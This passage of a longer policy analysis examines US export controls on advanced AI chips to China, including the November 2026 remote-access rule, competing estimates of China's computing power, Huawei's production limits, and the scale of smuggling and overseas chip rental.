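| Chip | TPP | Policy on sales to China | Chips needed to exceed the rental limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | Case by case | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Case by case | 574 |
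| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | Presumption of denial | 223 |

The January rule, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers. The exporter must also show that making the chips won't divert factory capacity from American orders, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an independent US laboratory must test a sample from each batch.

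Few of these provisions have had much trade to regulate. American officials approved some H200 sales, but Beijing refused to admit the shipments, and Nvidia halted its supply to the Chinese market. Chinese companies plainly wanted American chips for use elsewhere, though Beijing's refusal may be a sign that China does not want them badly at home. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would provide about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had at the end of 2025. BIS returned all the applications without action.

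### Chinese companies abroad

Those applications were necessary because the licence requirement depends on who owns the chips as well as where they are. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company operates in Malaysia. The Diffusion rule moved that requirement to another part of the regulations, and when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that it did. But BIS allowed existing data centres to keep using their chips "until further notice".

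The guidance did not cover Chinese companies that rented chips from Malaysian or Singaporean owners. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and calls the legal position before November 2026 "less settled". Many companies treated renting as legal.

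### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* in mid-November, and it took effect on the 19th. "Interim final" means that a rule applies at once while the public can still comment. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule at all. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.)

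The central provision, section 744.24, requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the sender knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s. That many chips would be enough for experiments and modest inference. At 40% utilisation, they would take about a year to complete a training run like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's and about fifty years to complete one like Grok 4's.

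The limit applies to each data centre, but sites that share work over a network count as one. Under this wording, a company could apparently rent small amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. It couldn't use them together for one large training run without linking the sites, but it could run a separate copy of a finished model at each one.

A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, or in Macau, so a foreign subsidiary of ByteDance is covered. The rule treats companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes the same way. According to the preamble, as quoted by Holland & Knight, the requirement also applies to a data centre whose customer isn't Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. So a Singaporean start-up couldn't rent the chips to train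 a model and then pass the weights to a Chinese company.

Suppliers must do much of the policing. A supplier counts as knowing of a forbidden use even if it is only aware that the use is highly probable. BIS expects the supplier to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls those customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knew of the forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

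The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the limit, BIS considers this a "transfer" that needs permission, even though the chips haven't moved. An operator that was already serving them must get a licence within 90 days of the effective date or "face future export restrictions". *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) reports that BIS's guidance of 1 December set a deadline of 17 February 2027 for some operators, and that BIS will consider each request case by case. If BIS grants most of the requests, the rule will have much less effect than its text suggests.

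BIS also claims that much of this rental was already illegal. The 2023 requirement covered chips exported "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now interprets that phrase to include chips for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. It advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the rule's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and they are hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that its regulations didn't cover computing services.

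Other provisions cover smuggling and chips made to Chinese designs. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS will consider each country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other penalties, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

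The rule removes some of the ways a foreign factory could certify that an advanced chip made to a Chinese design wasn't meant for a data centre. ChinaTalk, citing the Financial Times, reports that TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. ChinaTalk expects BIS to approve most phone chips eventually but is less sure about data centre chips.

### What the law still allows

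The most obvious gap is in the United States. Section 744.24 covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so a Chinese company can rent a chip installed in Virginia without triggering the new licence requirement. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Until it does, the rule is stricter for a cluster in Johor than for an identical one near Washington, although the American one is presumably easier to monitor.

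A second gap concerns recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that a user sees. A data centre can supply Chinese companies with any amount of computing power if they use it only for such systems and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the definition of a recommender system excludes anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software. But the same chips can often run either kind of system. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites that ChinaTalk tracks in Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. Checking that such a customer never trains a language model on those chips would require close monitoring, and ChinaTalk says it is up to BIS to decide how to do this.

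The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over cloud access to controlled technology, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale infers from that support that BIS thought it needed the new power, and doubts that existing law supports every part of the rule. The firm adds that BIS hasn't identified which prohibition the licences for existing data centres would lift. An operator could raise both points in court.

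Two other bills would tighten the controls on hardware. The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to adopt American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China. Any of the three bills that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse.

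No general export rule now covers closed model weights. Stealing them is still a crime under American computer intrusion and trade secret laws, but those laws do little against a foreign intelligence service whose officers never enter the United States. An American company may face fewer restrictions on storing its best model in a foreign data centre than it would have under the Diffusion rule. The operator of that same data centre, however, needs a licence to rent more than 758 H100s to a Chinese customer.

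## How much computing power does China have, and where does it fall short?

Neither the Chinese government nor Chinese companies publish a full count of their AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate it. Their central estimates range from the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025 to 4.6 million in October 2026. Even the lowest estimate seems ample for a training run of Grok 4's size, which needs about 100,000 H100s for five months. China falls short because of who has the chips, how well they suit training, and how many more American companies have.

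### Estimates of the total

ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's computing power in April 2026, by analysts who worked separately until they had finished. The first, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, adds up the chips that China bought legally, smuggled, made itself or rented abroad. The total is 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The figure for legal purchases is the most certain because the sellers are public companies, but it is only about 460,000 H100e. Almost half of that comes from about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100e and suit inference better than training.

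ChinaTalk's second estimate, by Nick Corvino, starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do. He reckons that chatbots, business software, recommendation, surveillance and other uses need about 237,000 H100e running continuously. Chips in service are rarely fully loaded, so he divides by 55% and gets 431,000. He adds 128,000 for training. Finally, he assumes that only 20% of China's AI chips are working at a given moment, while the rest are in reserve, in transit, between jobs or not yet fully online:

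(431,000 + 128,000) / 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million.

The agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. Corvino considers 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, and the total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. The 20% figure is also hard to reconcile with Chinese complaints of a shortage, since it means four in five chips are idle.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips smuggled into China through 2025 amount to about 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of the country's total. This implies a total of about 2 million H100e, which includes chips that China smuggled, made or legally bought, but not those it rents abroad. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, ChinaTalk's analysts put the rented chips at about 1 million H100e. Subtracting these from ChinaTalk's total leaves 1.8 million, close to Epoch's figure.

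The highest estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, IFP put China's supply at 4.6 million H100e in October 2026 and expected 8.8 million in 2027, about 65% of it on American-designed chips. IFP made that forecast before the November rule on remote access, and assumed that rented compute would grow from 1 million H100e to 2.8 million, over two-fifths of the expected increase. If rentals stayed level, the 2027 figure would be about 7 million.

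IFP's total is 1.8 million H100e higher than ChinaTalk's, though both put rental at about 1 million. Smuggling explains some of the difference. IFP attributes a fifth of China's supply to it, according to Hindustan Times, which is about 900,000 H100e, or roughly twice ChinaTalk's figure. The remaining gap of about 1.3 million must come from chips that China made or legally bought. Chinese factories made some of those between April and October, but Huawei's output for all of 2026 is probably below 900,000 H100e, so the two sources probably also disagree about how many chips China already had in April. IFP's figure still falls just inside ChinaTalk's range.

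### The American lead

Estimates of the American lead range from threefold to about 25-fold, mainly because they count different things.

| What is compared | US lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips, fast or slow | 3 to 1 | CSIS |
| Computing power delivered since 2022 | 7 to 1 | Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* |
| Training compute | 16 to 1 | IFP, reported by ServerNews |
| Computing power made in 2026, Nvidia against Huawei | 25 to 1 | Epoch AI |

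CSIS counted 14.3 million chips for the United States and 4.6 million for China. The second number matches IFP's 4.6 million H100e only by coincidence. Counting chips overstates China's share of computing power because its chips are slower. The investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reports, from Epoch AI's customs data, that China has accounted for 18% of the world's AI chips since 2022 but less than 10% of their computing power. The American share of new computing power was about 60 to 63% a year until 2024, and 78% in the first half of 2026.

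80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* applies the 16-fold figure to all AI computing power, but ServerNews describes it as covering only training. If both the sevenfold and the 16-fold figures are right, China either devotes a smaller share of its chips to training or gets less training out of them than their peak speed suggests.

IFP also tried to convert this lead into time. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a 16-fold advantage in training compute should put American models about thirteen months ahead, but the actual lead is about six and a half months. IFP attributes most of the difference to distillation, so thirteen months is a rough estimate of how far behind China would be if it couldn't copy American models. The estimate depends on an assumed relation between compute and test scores, and not all of the compute gap is due to export controls.

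### How China makes its own chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory that supplies them with data. Huawei designs Ascend, the leading Chinese line of AI chips. The state-backed foundry SMIC makes most of the new logic dies, and the memory maker CXMT is trying to replace the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei used to get from South Korea. Each of these steps limits how many Ascend chips can be made.

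In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI puts the 8-bit speed of Huawei's new Ascend 950 at about half that of the four-year-old H100. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the one that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, uses for Nvidia's latest chips fits about 224 million. Huawei can compensate with larger dies or more dies per chip, but larger dies fail more often. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is

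*Y* = e^(−*DA*),

where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the area of the die. The 950's predecessor, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Suppose that 40% of such dies work. On the same process, 58% of dies measuring 400 square millimetres would work, and more of them fit on each wafer. Huawei chose about that size for the 950, probably for this reason, and gave up some peak speed to get it.

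SMIC's yields are secret. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of yields below 50%, against 90% at TSMC for the same class of chip. SMIC is expanding, however. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) quotes a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that SMIC's production of Ascend dies would grow about 2.75-fold during 2026.

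Until recently Huawei didn't need many dies from SMIC. Blablová and Rahman report that TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei's shell companies after the controls came in (TSMC says it complied with the rules). Each 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for about a million chips. Huawei also stockpiled Korean memory. Epoch AI expects Huawei to run out of both the TSMC dies and the Korean memory in 2026.

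Memory is now the main bottleneck. CXMT has begun making HBM3, a generation that Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. Huawei has adapted by making two versions of the 950. The 950PR uses slower, more plentiful memory and is meant for processing users' prompts, a stage of inference that depends more on arithmetic than on memory. The 950DT uses the scarce HBM. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimate of what Huawei will make in 2026. The last column multiplies the number of units by each chip's peak speed relative to an H100.

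| Chip | Units | Memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

The column adds up to about 870,000 H100e, close to the 880,000 that Epoch AI gives for all 1.5 million chips. Less than a seventh of that total comes from chips with Chinese HBM. Over a third comes from 910Cs, which Huawei can't keep making without more foreign memory.

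Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in the same year, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the range. Broadcom is another American supplier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts its shipments of processors for Google at 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Huawei will make all year.

IFP's lower estimate, from December 2025, puts Chinese output at 1 to 2% of American production in 2026, based on how many dies and how much HBM China could make itself. Epoch AI also counts leftover foreign parts and chips without HBM, which probably explains much of the difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* deliberately assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026, more than Epoch AI expects, and still put Huawei at only 4% of Nvidia's computing power.

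The share could fall over the next few years even as production rises. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable HBM as China produces in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips are also improving quickly.

Banks' forecasts sound much more optimistic about China, but they measure Chinese chipmakers' share of the domestic market, which can rise simply because foreign chips stop arriving. UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, as Hindustan Times reports. Morgan Stanley expects 70% by the end of the decade, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* (2026). Meanwhile, Nvidia's shipments to China fell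 44% in the first half of 2026, to 678,000 chips, according to data from the market research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Even if Chinese companies make nearly all of the AI chips China buys in 2028, the country could still have only a small fraction of the American supply.

### What one developer can train on

If a single Chinese company owned every chip that Huawei makes in 2026 and trained on them all at 30% utilisation, it could complete six simultaneous runs of Grok 4's size in about five months. This weakens the first premise, that export controls limit how large a model China can train, because the country as a whole could train several models of that size even without smuggled or rented chips.

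China's supply of computing power is split among dozens of developers, according to Blablová and Rahman. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts DeepSeek's share of the world's AI computing power at barely 1%. State support has not always helped. RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025) criticises the "inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies". China is building a national network to pool the computing power of public and private data centres, but sharing spare capacity is much easier than joining distant sites into one training cluster. Chips constantly exchange results during training, and even the links inside a data centre often slow them down.

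The chips are also spread across many sites. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) found that China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres by mid-2024. One of the bigger ones is Huawei's at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that it held 81,000 H100e in August 2026 and will hold 141,000 in early 2028. At 30% utilisation, the whole site as of August would need about eight months for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI puts the site's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

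A developer also can't easily combine different makes of chip. IDC counted about 2 million AI accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia had 34% of the market and Huawei 28%, followed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 7%, Cambricon with 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4% and Hygon with 3%. Cunningham (2026) explains in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that these chips can't simply be put into one tightly synchronised cluster, because they use different software, number formats and links. A developer can still use the mismatched chips for experiments, testing and inference, and keep a uniform set for the main run, so the mixture wastes less than it might seem to.

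ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* compares two imaginary countries that each have 2 million H100e. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the newest, tightly connected in a few data centres. The other has about 7 million, most of them old or built for inference. ChinaTalk argues that only the first could train the next generation of frontier models and that adding more weak chips wouldn't help the second. The article replies to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had asked why China couldn't just use four or ten times as many chips, since it has plenty of energy. ChinaTalk is right that the second country would get less from its chips, but it doesn't calculate how much less, and Chinese companies have since done large training runs on weak chips.

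Finally, most chips are used for other work. Corvino estimates that all of China's production training runs take about 298 million H100e-hours a year, only a fifth more than the 246 million that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4 alone. He scaled this up from DeepSeek's disclosed training run for V3, so his estimate would miss any company that secretly trained a much larger model. But if he is roughly right, Chinese developers were not training models of Grok 4's size in early 2026, regardless of whether the country had enough chips to do so.

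CSIS considers the concentration of China's chips more important than the national total, and believes China already has access to enough for a training run on about 100,000 chips. AI Futures Project's forecast had China starting to gather its chips into a single national effort in 2026. The government could presumably order this, but companies would have to give up chips they use to serve customers and train their own models.

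The first premise is therefore true, but more narrowly than people usually state it. The controls make it hard for any one Chinese developer to match the largest American training runs of the same year while also running the experiments behind them, but they don't prevent China from training a model of a given size. All the chips Huawei will make in 2026 will provide about as much computing power as OpenAI already had for research and development at the end of 2025. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, a run one year after Grok 4's would occupy all of Huawei's 2026 chips for nearly four months. A government that badly wanted one such model could probably get it by pooling chips, so the controls limit competing Chinese companies more than they would limit a national project.

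### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have long preferred to train on Nvidia's chips. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had used Western hardware to train over 90% of the 130 language models they examined from Epoch AI's database of notable Chinese models from 2017 to 2024. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024. Huawei's software was a large part of why developers preferred Nvidia. They complained of bugs, crashes and poor documentation, and Huawei sent engineers to big customers to help them move their training code. ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep Nvidia's for training.

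The strongest evidence that this is changing comes from Meituan, a food delivery and local services company. In June 2026 it said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham checked whether this was plausible. The model activates about 48 billion parameters for each token and was trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, so training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Meituan said its chips had less memory than an 80-gigabyte H800, which rules out Huawei's newer chips and suggests the older Ascend 910B or something similar. Assuming 30% utilisation and time lost to failures and restarts, Cunningham estimates the run took about 33 days.

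Meituan says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model. That would be impressive on a cluster of that size, but nobody outside the company can confirm it. LongCat performs about as well as Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models. The 50,000 Ascend 910Bs amount to only about 19,000 H100e. At the same pace, those chips would need four and a half years for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

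DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips is less clear. When the company released a preview of V4 in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training. That could mean the main training run, or only later stages such as reinforcement learning. In July, someone leaked a transcript of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors. According to Cunningham, Liang said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia B-series chips.

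Cunningham finds Liang's four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but too generous to Huawei for training, where he estimates that one Nvidia GB300 matches eight to ten Ascend 910Cs or 950DTs. He estimates that 16,000 Ascends could probably serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of its reinforcement learning. They would make a poor cluster for training a frontier model. If they are 950s, they amount to about 8,000 H100e and would need three to seven years for a run the size of Grok 4's, depending on the number format. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve their Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

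Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips could do a training run like the one for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146, though he had to guess the number of training tokens. The same number of GB300s could in theory finish in five days. He thinks a company with 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for most of a year could develop a model of K3's size mostly on Chinese hardware. Huawei should make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so one or two well-supplied companies could do this, but not all of the companies now competing.

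### What Chinese companies say

Several Chinese executives have said publicly that their companies are short of chips. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told analysts in late 2026 that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said its computing deficit could get worse over the next two years. Alibaba will increasingly train its Qwen models on chips from T-Head. These statements are more credible because telling investors that products will be late hurts a company, though executives also have reasons to blame suppliers for slow progress.

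Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have the most chips. Hindustan Times reports that they have probably stockpiled large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips, and that they get the best Chinese chips first. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are in a much weaker position. They don't make a profit and have to keep releasing new models to raise money, so a missed training run could threaten their survival. If the Chinese state stole an American model and shared it, these smaller developers would save the most time, but they would have the fewest chips to run it on.

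## How far do smuggling and overseas rental make up the shortfall?

By late 2026, Chinese companies were getting nearly half of their computing power through the two main ways around the export controls, renting chips abroad and smuggling them in. IFP estimated that rented chips supplied 24% and smuggled Nvidia chips 22%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. On those figures, rental and smuggling almost doubled the computing power China had from its own factories and lawful imports. Smuggled chips stay in China once they arrive, but the United States can cut off access to chips rented abroad, and it began to do so in November 2026.

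### How smuggling works

Smuggling starts with a buyer outside China that Nvidia or a server maker will accept, usually a front company. The buyer orders servers, claims it will use them itself and sends them on to China through one or more other countries. An April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP lists recent American cases. Prosecutors say that one front company, ALX Solutions, sent at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia, while companies in Hong Kong and mainland China paid for them. In another case, warehouse workers relabelled Nvidia chips with an invented brand name, "SANDKYAN", and declared them as "adapters". Prosecutors say that the group exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips, and one defendant has pleaded guilty.

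Inside China the trade is fairly open, because Chinese law doesn't forbid the sale of chips that the United States restricts. Epoch AI has collected journalists' reports on it. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A broker who calls himself William arranged the sale of 2,400 chips to an appliance company for $120 million. The order was so large that Nvidia carried out an on-site inspection. Buyers can pay 1.5 to 2 times the original price, so the controls at least make these chips more expensive.

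Very little of this trade appears in public records. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, by C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, often in large mixed orders through small regional resellers. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that C4ADS also traced $13.4 million of Nvidia processors through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Together these sums are less than 1% of the amount prosecutors allege in the largest single smuggling case. Any estimate of the total therefore depends heavily on a guess about how much of the trade has gone undetected.

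### How many chips

Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade. It began with public allegations that chips had left legitimate supply chains in 2024 and 2025, which added up to about 282,000 H100e. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and then increased it to allow for undiscovered smuggling:

smuggled chips ≈ (alleged chips × share that really reached China) / share detected.

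Epoch assumed that about a quarter of diversion is detected, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%, and its median estimate of total diversion was 530,000 H100e. A quarter of that is about 130,000, so Epoch in effect discounted what journalists and prosecutors have alleged by more than half. With the same 130,000 detected, the total would be 1.3 million at a 10% detection rate and about 165,000 at 80%. The detection rate affects the estimate more than any other input, and Epoch chose it partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25% and 33%.

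Epoch's other estimate starts from the sellers inside China. It multiplies the number of vendors, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median is 700,000 H100e. Epoch averaged the two sets of simulations, with more weight on the allegations, and arrived at 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The result is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 because averaging lopsided distributions pushes the median up. The combined interval is narrower than either estimate's own, which may be overconfident because both estimates draw on some of the same press reports and probably count some of the same chips.

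There are two other public estimates, one for 2024 from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one from ChinaTalk that extends CNAS's work to 2025. The table uses Epoch's comparison of all three estimates.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90% range in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
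| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The similarity of these figures is weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch based its model of the Chinese resale market on CNAS's method. The estimates differ more in H100e than in number of chips because Epoch thinks more of the chips were recent. It estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which reporters had found widely available on the Chinese market.

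IFP's 22% share comes to about 1 million H100e by October 2026. If both IFP and Epoch are right, smugglers brought in about 350,000 more H100e in the first ten months of 2026. That is not much below the 2025 pace, even though American investigators had disrupted several large operations.

### Two cases that dominate the count

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 H100e in Epoch's list of allegations, so the strength of the evidence in each matters.

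In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two associates with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, they are accused of using dummy servers and fabricated documents to fool compliance auditors. Prosecutors allege that the company that bought the servers could not store or use so many, and that most went on to China through brokers. But the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, all in April and May 2025. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100e, so $510 million would be about 29,000 in proportion. Epoch's model assumes that at least half of the full amount arrived, which fits the prosecutors' wider claims, but the charges are unproven.

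The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia, has grown since Epoch made its estimate, though none of it is a court finding. At the time, Bloomberg had reported that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch counted the missing 50,000, mostly Blackwells, as 111,000 H100e of possible smuggling. The gap doesn't prove where the chips went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. ChinaTalk has since reported that the Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, and that the company has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. A Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times cites unnamed people who said Megaspeed had arranged for billions of dollars'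 worth of top chips to go to China.

There is also some evidence of who uses the smuggled chips. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next big model on "several thousand" banned Blackwells, and a senior American official told Reuters two months later that the company was using such chips. Industry insiders quoted by Hindustan Times say that China has built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, but that these fall far short of its training needs. In theory, 660,000 H100e could complete six runs of Grok 4's size at once in about five months, but many of the chips went to separate buyers in lots of a few hundred or a few thousand, too few for a run of that size.

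### Renting chips abroad

Renting requires no smuggling, because the chips never enter China. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that large cloud companies were investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers had reserved much of it in contracts of five to seven years. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities had also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

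Earlier controls had pushed companies towards renting. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* relays a Financial Times report that companies moved steadily to data centres in Singapore and Malaysia after April 2025, when Washington restricted the H20. Alibaba and ByteDance trained parts of their newest models there. DeepSeek was an exception because it had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips to keep training in China.

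A single overseas contract can be very large by Chinese standards. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites a report that ByteDance was using Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company whose hardware had until then been worth about $100 million, to access 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. Those chips have about the same peak speed as 82,000 H100s, so the cluster would roughly match Huawei's entire site at Horinger. At 40% utilisation, the Malaysian cluster could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months.

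Most of the rented chips are in the Malaysian state of Johor, next to Singapore. In Epoch AI's data on data centres with probable Chinese tenants, ChinaTalk found about 94% of the tenants' overseas computing power at three Johor sites, two run by DayOne and one by Bridge Data Centres. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site in Batam, Indonesia. Between January and October 2026 these sites added about 700,000 H100e, four-fifths of what Huawei is likely to produce all year. In July Michael Kratsios, a White House science official, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Gear Live notes that nobody has adjudicated this allegation.

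Estimates of rental's share of Chinese computing power range from a fifth to more than a third. IFP puts it at 24%, and Hutong Research, an independent Chinese advisory firm, puts it at roughly 30%, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. ChinaTalk's estimate was more than a third in April and about a fifth in November, though it warns that its November numbers are illustrative. Estimates of the amount rented are much closer together than the shares. IFP's percentage equals about 1.1 million H100e, and ChinaTalk's figures were about 1 million in April and 1.2 million in November. ChinaTalk's share fell because its estimate of China's other chips rose. If 1.2 million H100e is a fifth of the total, China has about 6 million, which is more than even IFP estimates.

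Rented chips matter more for frontier training than for AI work in general. Large training runs need many closely connected chips, so ChinaTalk recalculated China's supply using only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Its estimate of rental's share rose from a fifth to a third, because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Rented chips are also newer. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs that four Chinese developers had used Blackwells, which they could only have rented or smuggled, for six of their leading models. Chinese companies also tend to save their Nvidia chips for the most important training runs, so a third may understate how much new flagship models depend on rental.

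### The November rule as a test

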